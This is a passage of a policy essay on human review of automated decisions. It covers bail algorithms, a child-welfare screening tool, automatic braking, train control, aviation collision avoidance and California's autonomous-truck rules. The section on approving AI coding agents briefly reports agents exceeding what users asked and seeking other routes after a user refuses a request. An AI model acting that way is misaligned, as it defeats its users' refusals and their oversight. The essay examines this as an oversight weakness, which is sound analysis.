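The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Fewer of them had worked in law enforcement, but they were otherwise similar to the rest in demographics and experience, and they overruled the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to things that predict little, such as an out-of-state address.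 They became much more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Judges may fail to learn from this partly because their feedback is one-sided. A judge may well hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but can't find out that a detained one would have behaved. Many of the Virginia judges interviewed for *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have.

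Virginia's experience also shows that an override isn't always a mistake. In the early 2000s the state began giving judges risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that the scores influenced sentences. Defendants just below the cut-off for a lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Overall, the scores didn't reduce imprisonment or produce a robust fall in reoffending, and judges seemed to use them less over time.

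Much of the disagreement was about age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, instead of the 15 points it would have risen if judges had always followed the recommendations. Someone who cares only about crime would count these overrides as errors, but a legislature that wants judges to weigh blame as well as risk could see them as the reason for having a judge. Critics who cite high override rates as evidence of bad judgement therefore need to show that reviewers had the same goal the system was designed for. Angelova and colleagues can largely show this for bail, but it is doubtful for sentencing.

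Political cover seems to explain other overrides. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet their sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame if a lenient decision went wrong. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences judges face for their decisions.

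### Two randomised trials

Randomised trials give a more favourable picture of judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Man and machine* (2026) calls this the first field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score that draws on age and criminal history. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial of the assessment, which some of the same researchers ran in four Utah counties. There, the judge decided from a paper file, with no hearing.

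In the table, a judge is "stricter" if they demanded cash bail where the tool recommended release without it, and "more lenient" in the reverse case. The tool made a recommendation in every case, even when the judge didn't see it.

| Share of all cases | Dane County (1,891 cases) | Utah (9,855 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge stricter, score hidden | 9.4% | 52.7% |
| Judge stricter, score shown | 7.4% | 46.1% |
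| Judge more lenient, score hidden | 20.7% | 5.0% |
| Judge more lenient, score shown | 17.1% | 5.6% |

The scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction uses its own formula to turn them into recommendations. In Dane County the judge was usually more lenient than the recommendation, and in Utah the judge was usually much stricter. This suggests much of the disagreement was about how strict to be in general, rather than about particular defendants. Seeing the score reduced disagreement by only about six percentage points in each place.

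In Dane County, showing the judge the score did not make the decisions more accurate. But the tool on its own did worse than the judge did, either with or without the score. It tended to recommend bail for more people who would not have offended if released. A large language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried in the judge's place also did worse, though it was a 2024 model.

This seems to contradict the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, but the two measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, which tests whether the judge or the algorithm is better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. The Dane County trial tested the tool's recommendations as local officials had set them. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge, without seeing its recommendations, demanded it in about 25%. A judge may therefore improve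 on a tool that is set too strictly without being any better at picking out dangerous people. Defenders can fairly claim this as a real benefit of human review, but officials could get much of the same benefit by making the tool less strict, if they know it is too strict.

### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

The strongest evidence in favor of human reviewers comes from the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20, using records such as past contact with welfare services and the courts. If the tool estimated a high enough risk that a child would be taken from home, it marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

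The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros in place of real values, so workers had seen wrong scores for some calls. Most of the errors were small, but some were large. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers had done in 11,802 calls up to December 2017. If the workers had simply followed the tool, two calls with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of investigation, however wrong one of the scores was.

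Workers did not simply follow the displayed scores. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. The county then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which supports the workers' choices. For calls that should have been marked mandatory, workers chose to investigate about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the tool had underestimated the risk to the child by more than 12 points. They therefore avoided most errors of omission, the kind reviewers are thought to be worst at catching.

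The workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all calls marked that way. A reanalysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found signs of slight automation bias on the wrongly marked calls, which workers could drop only with a supervisor's approval, but there were only 41 of them. The paper also cautions that the fault didn't affect calls at random. Calls with scores that were too low may have been visibly riskier, though the county offered those families services at a high rate, which suggests that the workers were right to investigate.

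The workers also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. They investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls, a gap of nine points. If the tool had picked the same number of calls by itself, the gap would have been 15 points.

These workers had several advantages that many reviewers lack. They had heard the allegation themselves and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information. Many had done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. They also had time to look, whereas the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues usually made up their minds from a single report containing the algorithm's recommendation, before a hearing that typically lasted less than five minutes. The Allegheny score was advice to someone already making the decision, while many human-in-the-loop rules give the reviewer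 a finished decision to approve. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the open question of whether newer workers, who have only known the job with the tool, would do as well.

The workers corrected individual cases but apparently didn't notice that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have noticed if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches the system's behaviour over many cases and can have it repaired. Somebody checking the totals could have seen that some values were coming back as zero far too often. A law that requires only a reviewer for each case doesn't provide for systemic oversight.

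### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents that write and run code have turned many more people into reviewers. Before an agent runs a command, opens a file or installs software, it may ask the user for permission. This is a pure form of human-in-the-loop review, and users have good reason to take it seriously because their own files are at risk.

Reviewers often approve requests too readily. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed the agents' actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request told the user too little. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security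 as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests show only a one-line command.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than a considered judgement that the agent is safe. The practitioners also described agents that did more than they had asked while staying within the permissions they had given. A person who approves each command may never be asked whether the work as a whole is what they wanted. When a user refuses a request, agents are designed to look for another way to reach the goal, so one refusal may not stop them.

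*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turn on automatic approval more often than newer users but also interrupt the agent more often. They move from being in the loop, approving each action, to being on the loop, monitoring the agent and stepping in. Interrupting requires some attention, so this isn't simply growing carelessness. But a count of interruptions doesn't show whether people stop the agent at the right moments, and people who keep using a coding agent long enough to gain experience may differ from those who give up.

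Developers have responded mainly by asking less often. Anthropic reports that Claude Code makes 84% fewer permission requests when it runs in a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach and lets it act within those limits without asking. The protection then depends on someone setting the limits correctly. Users can also reduce interruptions by choosing "always allow" for a type of command, but nothing then limits the damage if a later command of that type is harmful. A law that required a person to approve every action would rule out the sandbox approach and bring back the frequent requests that led users to automatic approval.

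### Would better training, explanations or interfaces fix this?

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these failures come from bad working conditions, and that reviewers need better ones. The Allegheny study supports this reply in principle, but the evidence on specific remedies is weaker.

Explanations have the most mixed record. They can help reviewers see why the system went wrong, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Spatola summarises a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and the person has a reason to make the effort. Similarly, Berger and colleagues found that explanations were associated with better results mainly where people also learned whether they had been right. In a loan or bail decision, working through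 the reasons for a risk score may take longer than reading the file.

Training is the remedy that laws mention most readily, but in the bail study, all of the judges had been trained on how the scoring worked, and 90% of them still did worse than the algorithm. Spatola argues for training in how people make decisions rather than in how to operate the tool. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider whether a defendant can afford bail, since the better judges did this. Both proposals are plausible, but neither Spatola nor Angelova and colleagues tested theirs on working reviewers. The Allegheny workers' advantage came from years on the job, and a short course on automation bias can't provide that experience.

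Some interfaces are designed to make reviewers think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing them the system's recommendation. Fogliato and colleagues report that experiments on such methods have had mixed results. Participants in workshops by Faas and colleagues preferred a different approach, in which they would learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses and then concentrate on borderline cases instead of checking everything. This preference is consistent with the arithmetic of selective review.

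A fourth remedy is to make reviewers answer for their decisions. In laboratory experiments, people who had to account for their choices showed less automation bias. Outside the laboratory, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges running for re-election, when public scrutiny is strongest. Just before the vote, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterwards they returned to their usual habits, and there was little change in misconduct. Scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more closely without improving their decisions, perhaps because a detention is easier to defend when the algorithm recommended it.

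If only some reviewers improve on the system, they could be allowed to overrule it while the rest follow its recommendations. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the best policy will differ from person to person. But the better reviewers are hard to identify, and they look much like the others in age, politics and experience. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the researchers could estimate what share of the judges beat the algorithm but generally couldn't reliably tell which ones.

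## Delay, and laws that require machines to act before people

Even a reviewer who never made a mistake would take time, and a correct decision is useless if it comes too late. When cases wait because there are too few reviewers, an employer can shorten the delay by paying for more of them. But spending more does little when someone is controlling a moving vehicle, because the limit is human reaction time.

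### Seconds on the road and hours in the queue

A car at 60 mph covers 88 feet every second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard and brake, the car travels 132 feet before it starts to slow down. Suppose the car needs 150 feet of braking to stop, and a stationary truck is 150 feet ahead. The driver has only 18 feet left for braking and hits the truck at about 56 mph. An automatic system that takes 0.2 seconds to brake also hits the truck, but at about 21 mph.

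If a law made the system ask the driver for approval before braking, the driver's reaction time would be added to the system's. After 1.7 seconds the car would reach the truck at almost its full speed.

Queues are harder to see. Suppose one reviewer checks an insurer's automated decisions and spends five minutes on each on average, and so can clear 12 an hour. If ten cases arrive each hour, the reviewer seems to have time to spare. But cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others, and a reviewer can't save the idle minutes of a quiet spell for the next rush. In the simplest model of a queue, where arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time a case spends waiting and under review is

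hours per case = 1 / (cases the reviewer can clear per hour − cases that arrive per hour)

When ten cases arrive each hour, each takes half an hour, and only five minutes of that is review. When 11.5 arrive, an increase of 15%, each takes two hours, which is four times as long. If 12 or more arrive each hour, the backlog keeps growing.

| Cases arriving per hour | Reviewers | Average review time | Average time until a decision |
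|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 11.5 | 1 | 5 minutes | 2 hours |
| 11.5 | 2 | 5 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| 11.5 | 1 | 4 minutes | 17 minutes |

Hiring a second reviewer nearly removes the delay but leaves each reviewer idle for about half the day. Telling the one reviewer to spend four minutes on each case instead of five cuts the delay from two hours to 17 minutes without adding to wages. A law that requires review but sets no staffing level therefore gives employers a reason to hurry their reviewers, which brings back the problem of rubber-stamping.

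The harm also depends on which cases have to wait. Under Washington State's physician-review law, a patient whose treatment the software approves doesn't have to wait for a physician. A law that required review of every decision would delay approvals too.

More staff can't help a driver who is 150 feet from a truck. For emergencies like this, lawmakers have sometimes required machines to act without waiting for human approval.

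### Trains that stop themselves

Positive train control brakes a train when its crew fails to. An onboard computer continuously calculates the train's stopping distance from its speed and weight and the slope and curve of the track. If the train is about to pass a stop signal, take a curve too fast or enter a section where people are working, the system first warns the engineer, who drives the train. If the engineer doesn't respond in time, the system applies the brakes and can then apply the emergency brakes. The crew can't release the brakes until the train has stopped completely, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system*.

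Congress made positive train control compulsory after a commuter train hit a freight train head-on in the Chatsworth area of Los Angeles on 12 September 2008, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. The commuter train's engineer had been texting and had passed a red signal. The Rail Safety Improvement Act, which became law the following month, ordered the largest freight railroads and the passenger operators to install the system on main lines that carry passengers or the most toxic cargo. Each railroad's equipment also had to work on the others' tracks, because railroads often lend one another locomotives.

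The Act set a deadline of the end of 2015. Installation was more complex than Congress had expected, so Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and let the government give some railroads until 2020. Shepardson (2020) reports in *Transportation Dept. Announces Railroads, Transit Systems Meet Key Safety Deadline* that the system was running on all 57,536 required route miles two days before the final deadline. The federal government had contributed about $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

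Funk (2023), in *Norfolk Southern's fiery Ohio derailment made railroad safety an issue*, puts the railroads' total cost at roughly $15 billion. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, has said that positive train control could have prevented more than 150 crashes since 1969, or about three a year. If the system prevents crashes at that rate for 30 years, the railroads will have paid roughly $170 million per crash prevented, before maintenance. This estimate is crude because the board's list may leave out many smaller accidents, but it suggests that the law is good value only if the crashes it prevents are often as bad as Chatsworth.

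The system also leaves a lot to the engineer. Funk reports the safety board's complaint that the system too often imposes a low speed limit and relies on the engineer to stop in time. It can't locate the back of a train, so it has trouble preventing rear-end collisions, and it can't stop a train for a car or a person on the track. Engineers sometimes have to switch it off to move trains around a yard, and a train can derail before the system reminds them to switch it back on.

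Positive train control also makes mistakes. Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study*, warn that it can seriously disrupt railroad operations by stopping or slowing trains unnecessarily. A needless stop can also delay the trains behind, as a slow reviewer delays everyone in the queue. But a train stopped needlessly is usually still safe, which is why a law can forbid the crew to cancel the braking.

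### Cars that brake for the driver

Automatic emergency braking is a harder case because a car that stops for no reason can cause a crash. These systems use sensors to detect an imminent collision, then warn the driver, brake if the driver hasn't, and brake harder if the driver has braked too gently. In 2021 Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to require these systems on all new passenger vehicles. The agency issued the rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, in May 2024.

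The standard covers cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. As NHTSA (2024) sets it out, each new vehicle must

- warn the driver and brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at speeds from about 6 to 90 mph, and for a pedestrian at speeds from about 6 to 45 mph;
- avoid touching the vehicle ahead, or a pedestrian dummy, in track tests at speeds of up to 62 mph;
- pass two tests of whether it brakes when there is no danger;
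- detect its own malfunctions, including a blocked sensor, and alert the driver.

FMVSS 127 is a performance standard that also makes automation compulsory. Manufacturers can choose when and how hard the car brakes, as long as it doesn't hit anything in the tests, but they may not fit a control whose only purpose is to switch the automatic braking off.

In its text of the rule, which carmakers later attached to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025), the agency predicts that the standard will save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries. In 2019, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people, and motor vehicles killed 6,272 pedestrians.

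About 90% of new light vehicles already had some form of automatic braking in 2022, because 20 carmakers had promised in 2016 to install it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, brokered the promise with NHTSA. The carmakers reached their last target this year, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). But the promise was modest, since a system qualified if it took 10 mph off the car's speed in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or 5 mph in both. NHTSA argued for a binding rule because most deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph. FMVSS 127 therefore mainly adds stronger braking, at higher speeds and in the dark.

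The crash studies measure the systems that carmakers installed voluntarily, not the stronger ones the standard requires. The largest study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. It linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. Owners of cars with automatic braking might drive more or less than other people, so the researchers adjusted for this using crashes that automatic braking can't affect. If cars without the system ran into the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 of those other crashes, and cars with it did so 51 times, the researchers would estimate a 49% reduction.

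Their actual estimate was 49.1%. Crashes that caused at least a moderate injury fell by 55.3%, and those that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 41.8%. The systems are also improving. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), which reports an earlier PARTS study, says the reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023.

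Pedestrians have gained much less. PARTS estimates that pedestrian braking reduced crashes with people outside vehicles by 8.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6% to 13.2%. The agency's 2024 rule cited an IIHS estimate of a 25 to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes. Darkness may explain part of the weak result, since 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. That share is also an argument for the standard, which tests pedestrian braking in the dark.

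The PARTS researchers knew which cars were built with automatic braking but not whether it was switched on when a car crashed. Every car in the study with automatic braking also had a forward collision warning. The 49% therefore combines crashes prevented by automatic braking with crashes prevented by drivers who heard the warning and braked in time. It is good evidence for fitting both systems but doesn't show how much of the benefit came from letting the machine act first.

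The break-even arithmetic for human reviewers also applies when the machine corrects the person. Suppose a group of cars would have 1,000 front-to-rear crashes a year and automatic braking prevents 490 of them. The total falls as long as false braking causes fewer than 490 new crashes. NHTSA has investigated false braking in an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. It had 475 reports, three of which involved crashes, with eight people injured. If the same share of all false brakings, about one in 160, led to a crash, the cars in the example could brake falsely some 78,000 times a year before causing as many crashes as automatic braking prevents. The true risk per false braking is probably lower, because people are more likely to report one when a crash follows.

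A stricter standard could change this balance. To avoid any contact at 62 mph, a car has to start braking farther away, when its sensors have had less time to identify what is ahead.

Good results in standard tests may also be weak evidence of how a car performs in other situations. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) describes tests of four 2026 models by AAA, the American motoring organisation. The cars avoided collisions in the standard intersection scenarios, but three of the four crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. The tests in FMVSS 127 cover braking for a vehicle ahead in the same lane and for pedestrians, so a car could meet the standard and still fail AAA's turning test.

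### The carmakers' challenge and the 2029 deadline

Carmakers objected to FMVSS 127 as soon as NHTSA issued it. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued that nobody had shown the no-contact requirement to be achievable. In the agency's tests of 2023 models, only one vehicle avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, and it did not do so on every run of the hardest test. Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to about 6 mph, and to let a vehicle pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven.

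NHTSA refused both requests. It replied that the successful vehicle cost less than the average car and that its makers had not designed it for the new standard. It also pointed to fast progress in IIHS tests at about 43 mph, where 56% of 2024 models avoided a stationary target on every run, up from 10% of 2023 models. American law also lets the agency set safety standards that force manufacturers to develop technology they don't yet have.

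*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes what happened next. The Alliance's president called the refusal "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive. On 17 January 2025 the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. Three days later the new Trump administration told agencies to reconsider rules that had not yet taken effect, and in February the court put the case on hold at the government's request. It was still on hold in April 2026.

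On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and giving small manufacturers until 2032. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, attributes the delay to preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency's administrator said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. As of early December 2026 the 2029 deadline is still the law, because the extension is only a proposal, open to public comment for 60 days after its official publication.

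Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension "an unnecessary delay". The group, an alliance that includes insurers, finds it odd that the Department of Transportation is postponing automatic braking while speeding up approval of autonomous vehicles, which depend on it. If NHTSA's own prediction is right, two more years without the standard could mean several hundred deaths that it would have prevented. The total would be less than twice the predicted 362 a year, because the full benefit comes only as new cars replace old ones.

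### Pilots who must follow the machine

International aviation rules give instructions from an airliner's collision-avoidance system priority over those from an air traffic controller. The system exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two planes are in danger of colliding, their systems coordinate and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots call this instruction a resolution advisory, and they usually fly the manoeuvre themselves.

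On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling the traffic alone while a colleague rested. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the Russian plane's collision-avoidance system signalled its crew to climb, and the cargo plane's system signalled its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their system, so both planes descended and collided. All 71 people on board died, many of them children.

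International guidance at the time was unclear about which instruction took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, then made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

The planes would have missed each other if both crews had followed their onboard systems. The controller didn't know what those systems had told the crews, so his instruction, though reasonable given what he knew, cancelled their protection. Überlingen is therefore strong evidence that letting people override machines can be dangerous when the machines are coordinating with each other. It doesn't show that the controller was unnecessary. The ground system that should have warned him was only partly working, and with better staffing, controllers might have noticed the conflict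 minutes earlier, when there was still time for a person to resolve it.

### Where a machine can safely go first

Anyone who claims that human approval always makes a system safer has to explain these three cases, in which waiting for approval would defeat the machine's purpose.

But they all concern a narrow emergency that engineers can define in advance and test repeatedly. In each, there is also an action that is nearly always safer than carrying on, such as stopping the train. A person still drives the train or car, and the machine intervenes only when that person seems to have failed. A good record at emergency braking is therefore weak evidence that software can do all the driving in a fully driverless vehicle.

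Software that refuses benefits has no safe default like braking, because stopping a payment may leave someone unable to pay rent and continuing it may waste public money. A legislature could set a default, such as continuing payments until a person has reviewed the case, but it would then be choosing who bears the losses from mistakes.

Cyber defence is more like the railway. Software can disconnect a computer that seems to be under attack within seconds, and a person can decide afterwards whether to reconnect it. Letting the machine act first makes sense where delay is harmful and people can easily undo the action. A needless disconnection still does some harm before it is reversed, which could be serious in a hospital, so that harm has to count when judging how easily an action can be undone.

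### Mandates that incumbents don't want

The carmakers' lawsuit complicates the charge that human-in-the-loop rules protect incumbents. Established firms can dislike rules that require machines as much as new entrants dislike rules that require people. Carmakers were willing to install automatic braking to a modest standard they chose themselves, but sued over a demanding one. The agency doubted that voluntary measures would be enough, because features such as electronic stability control had reached only about 70% of vehicles when it promoted them through its public ratings without requiring them.

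The railroads' record is less clear. They needed 12 years and two extensions, but the system was hard to build, and missing a deadline doesn't by itself show that they opposed the law.

Pedestrian braking helps explain the resistance, because the buyer pays for the better sensors while the person who benefits most is outside the car. Defenders of human review make the same argument about firms that drop a useful reviewer, since the firm pays for the review and other people benefit. If this argument can justify requiring a machine, it can also justify requiring a person. In both cases the regulator still has to show that the requirement reduces the harm.

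Employers can also cite mandated automation as a reason to cut the workers it was supposed to assist. Railroads have suggested that positive train control makes the second crew member in the cab unnecessary. Funk notes that the unions have long opposed one-person crews on safety grounds.

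## Who supports rules that keep a person on board

Railway unions defend two-person crews on safety grounds, and their members' jobs depend on those crews. Many human-presence rules are backed both by people who believe the rule will save lives and by people who would earn a living from it. Critics see these rules as a way for existing workers to protect their jobs, while supporters see them as safety rules that also keep people employed. For driverless cars, crash data now make it possible to check part of the safety claim.

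### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). While reviewing expensive regulations for the government in the 1970s, he was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he would get rid of the rules. He explained this using the example of laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because their legal competitors had to close on Sundays.

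No politician can openly vote to enrich bootleggers, so the Baptists provide the public reason for the rule. The bootleggers expect to profit from it and spend some of that profit on politics. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), adds that the Baptists also watch for violations, so the bootleggers don't have to. A rule backed by both groups tends to last, because anyone who wants to repeal it has to overcome both a moral case and a financial interest.

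The theory also helps explain why such rules tend to specify a method instead of a result. In a 1983 article, Yandle complained about a rule that made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack. Suppose a plant has two stacks that emit 100 tons each, and cutting a ton costs $10 at one and $100 at the other. A 20% cut at both stacks costs $2,200. If the rule required only a total cut of 40 tons, the plant could make it all at the cheaper stack for $400. Yandle thought regulators preferred the expensive version because a simple, uniform rule gives them fewer decisions to get wrong and is easier to enforce.

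Special interests have their own reason, which he explained in 1999. A performance standard rewards whoever finds the cheapest way to meet it, so firms that already use a particular method would rather have the law name that method. His example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, even if the station burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did interests tied to high-sulphur coal from the eastern states, since a station that must buy a scrubber anyway has less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west.

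A rule that requires a driver in every autonomous truck has the same form. If the law instead limited how often trucks could crash, a company could meet the limit with better software and no driver. Requiring a driver protects the job however good the software gets. Safety campaigners may prefer this rule too, because an inspector can easily see whether someone is in the cab. Yandle included workers from the start, listing "technological change" among the things that industry and labour want protection from.

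### Two vetoes and a lawsuit in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates autonomous vehicles under a 2012 law. Its rules allowed driverless cars but banned autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more, because heavy vehicles do more damage in a crash. In January 2023, a day before the DMV held a workshop on lifting the ban, a legislator introduced Assembly Bill (AB) 316, which would have required a trained safety operator in every autonomous vehicle of that size.

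The bill's supporters cited both safety and jobs. In the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 316* (2023), an official analysis, the California Labor Federation warns that a big rig braking suddenly on a freeway could cause mass casualties and that hackers could turn trucks into weapons. It also says the bill "protects jobs and public safety". Technology companies and the state Chamber of Commerce called the bill a "one-size-fits all technology ban" and wanted the DMV and the highway patrol to set the standards. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) reports that the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, sponsored the bill and that highway safety advocates backed it.

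California's bill to require a human in autonomous trucks passed the Assembly 69 to 4 and the Senate 36 to 2, according to TTNews' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2023, saying existing law gave the DMV all the power it needed. Both margins exceeded the two-thirds that California requires to override a veto, but the legislature did not override this one.

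A second bill followed in 2024, and the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286* (2024) sets out its terms. By 2030, or five years after testing began, the DMV would report to the legislature on how the trucks had affected safety and employment and recommend whether to keep the operator. The legislature would then hold a hearing, and the DMV would have to wait at least another year before letting a truck run commercially without an operator. Even then, the operator would have to stay unless the legislature and the governor expressly approved the change.

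Newsom (2024) vetoed this bill too. He pointed out that 35 jurisdictions had authorised tests of heavy autonomous vehicles and that California was the only state still actively prohibiting them. He called the choice between innovation and protecting workers a "false binary", and said the bill's backers had turned down several rounds of amendments from his office.

The DMV lifted its ban on 28 April 2026. A company must now test its heavy vehicles for 500,000 miles with a safety driver, and then another 500,000 without one, before it can apply to run them commercially, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. The rules set standards for the remote staff who assist vehicles and let police cite the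 company when its vehicle breaks a traffic law.

Both sides accepted a safety driver at the beginning but disagreed about who decides when the driver may leave, and on what evidence. Teamsters California (2026) complained that the DMV was making major policy "behind closed doors" and said that "there's no substitute for a human driver behind the wheel".

Teamsters California sued the DMV on 5 August 2026. In its release, the union calls self-driving trucks "an existential threat to the livelihoods" of its members and says that the DMV failed to consider the danger to other motorists. Its main legal argument is that the DMV skipped a required economic assessment. California requires this Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment for any regulation with at least $50 million in costs or benefits in its first year. The DMV put the cost at $5.8 million and did not do the assessment. Riquelmy reports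 in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the union estimates direct costs of almost $288 million, or almost $576 million with indirect costs, mostly by counting what truck companies would spend on vehicles, buildings and staff in California. The union wants the court to set the rules aside until the DMV has done the assessment.

The DMV said the rules were unlikely to eliminate jobs, and the union says they could eventually eliminate more than 200,000. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because job losses could start small and grow. Few drivers may lose work in the first year, while each company still has to complete 500,000 test miles with safety drivers in its heavy vehicles. The AB 316 analysis cites a study from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which opposed the bill, estimating that full adoption could put about 461,000 long-distance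 drivers' jobs at risk, though gradually.

The lawsuit depends largely on how to count first-year costs, so it could succeed or fail whether or not driverless trucks are safer than human drivers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the union's approach "obstructionist".

The suit hasn't stopped testing. The truck developers Aurora and Kodiak were among the first to receive permits (Lockridge 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). But politics may change the rules before a court does. *California politics could cause a reversal on autonomous trucks* (DiFeliciantonio 2026) describes union leaders pressing the Democratic candidates for governor to break with Newsom on the issue. One candidate, Tom Steyer, answered a question about requiring safety drivers with "There are safety issues. There are employment issues." Another,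 Xavier Becerra, promised to reverse the rules on heavy vehicles. Becerra won the election on 3 November (Kuang 2026, *California picks Xavier Becerra to replace Gavin Newsom as governor*).

*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of Yandle's theory, finds that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly from one administration to the next. California may soon provide another example, since the union's interest and safety case will be the same after Newsom leaves office in January.

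### Boston and Minneapolis

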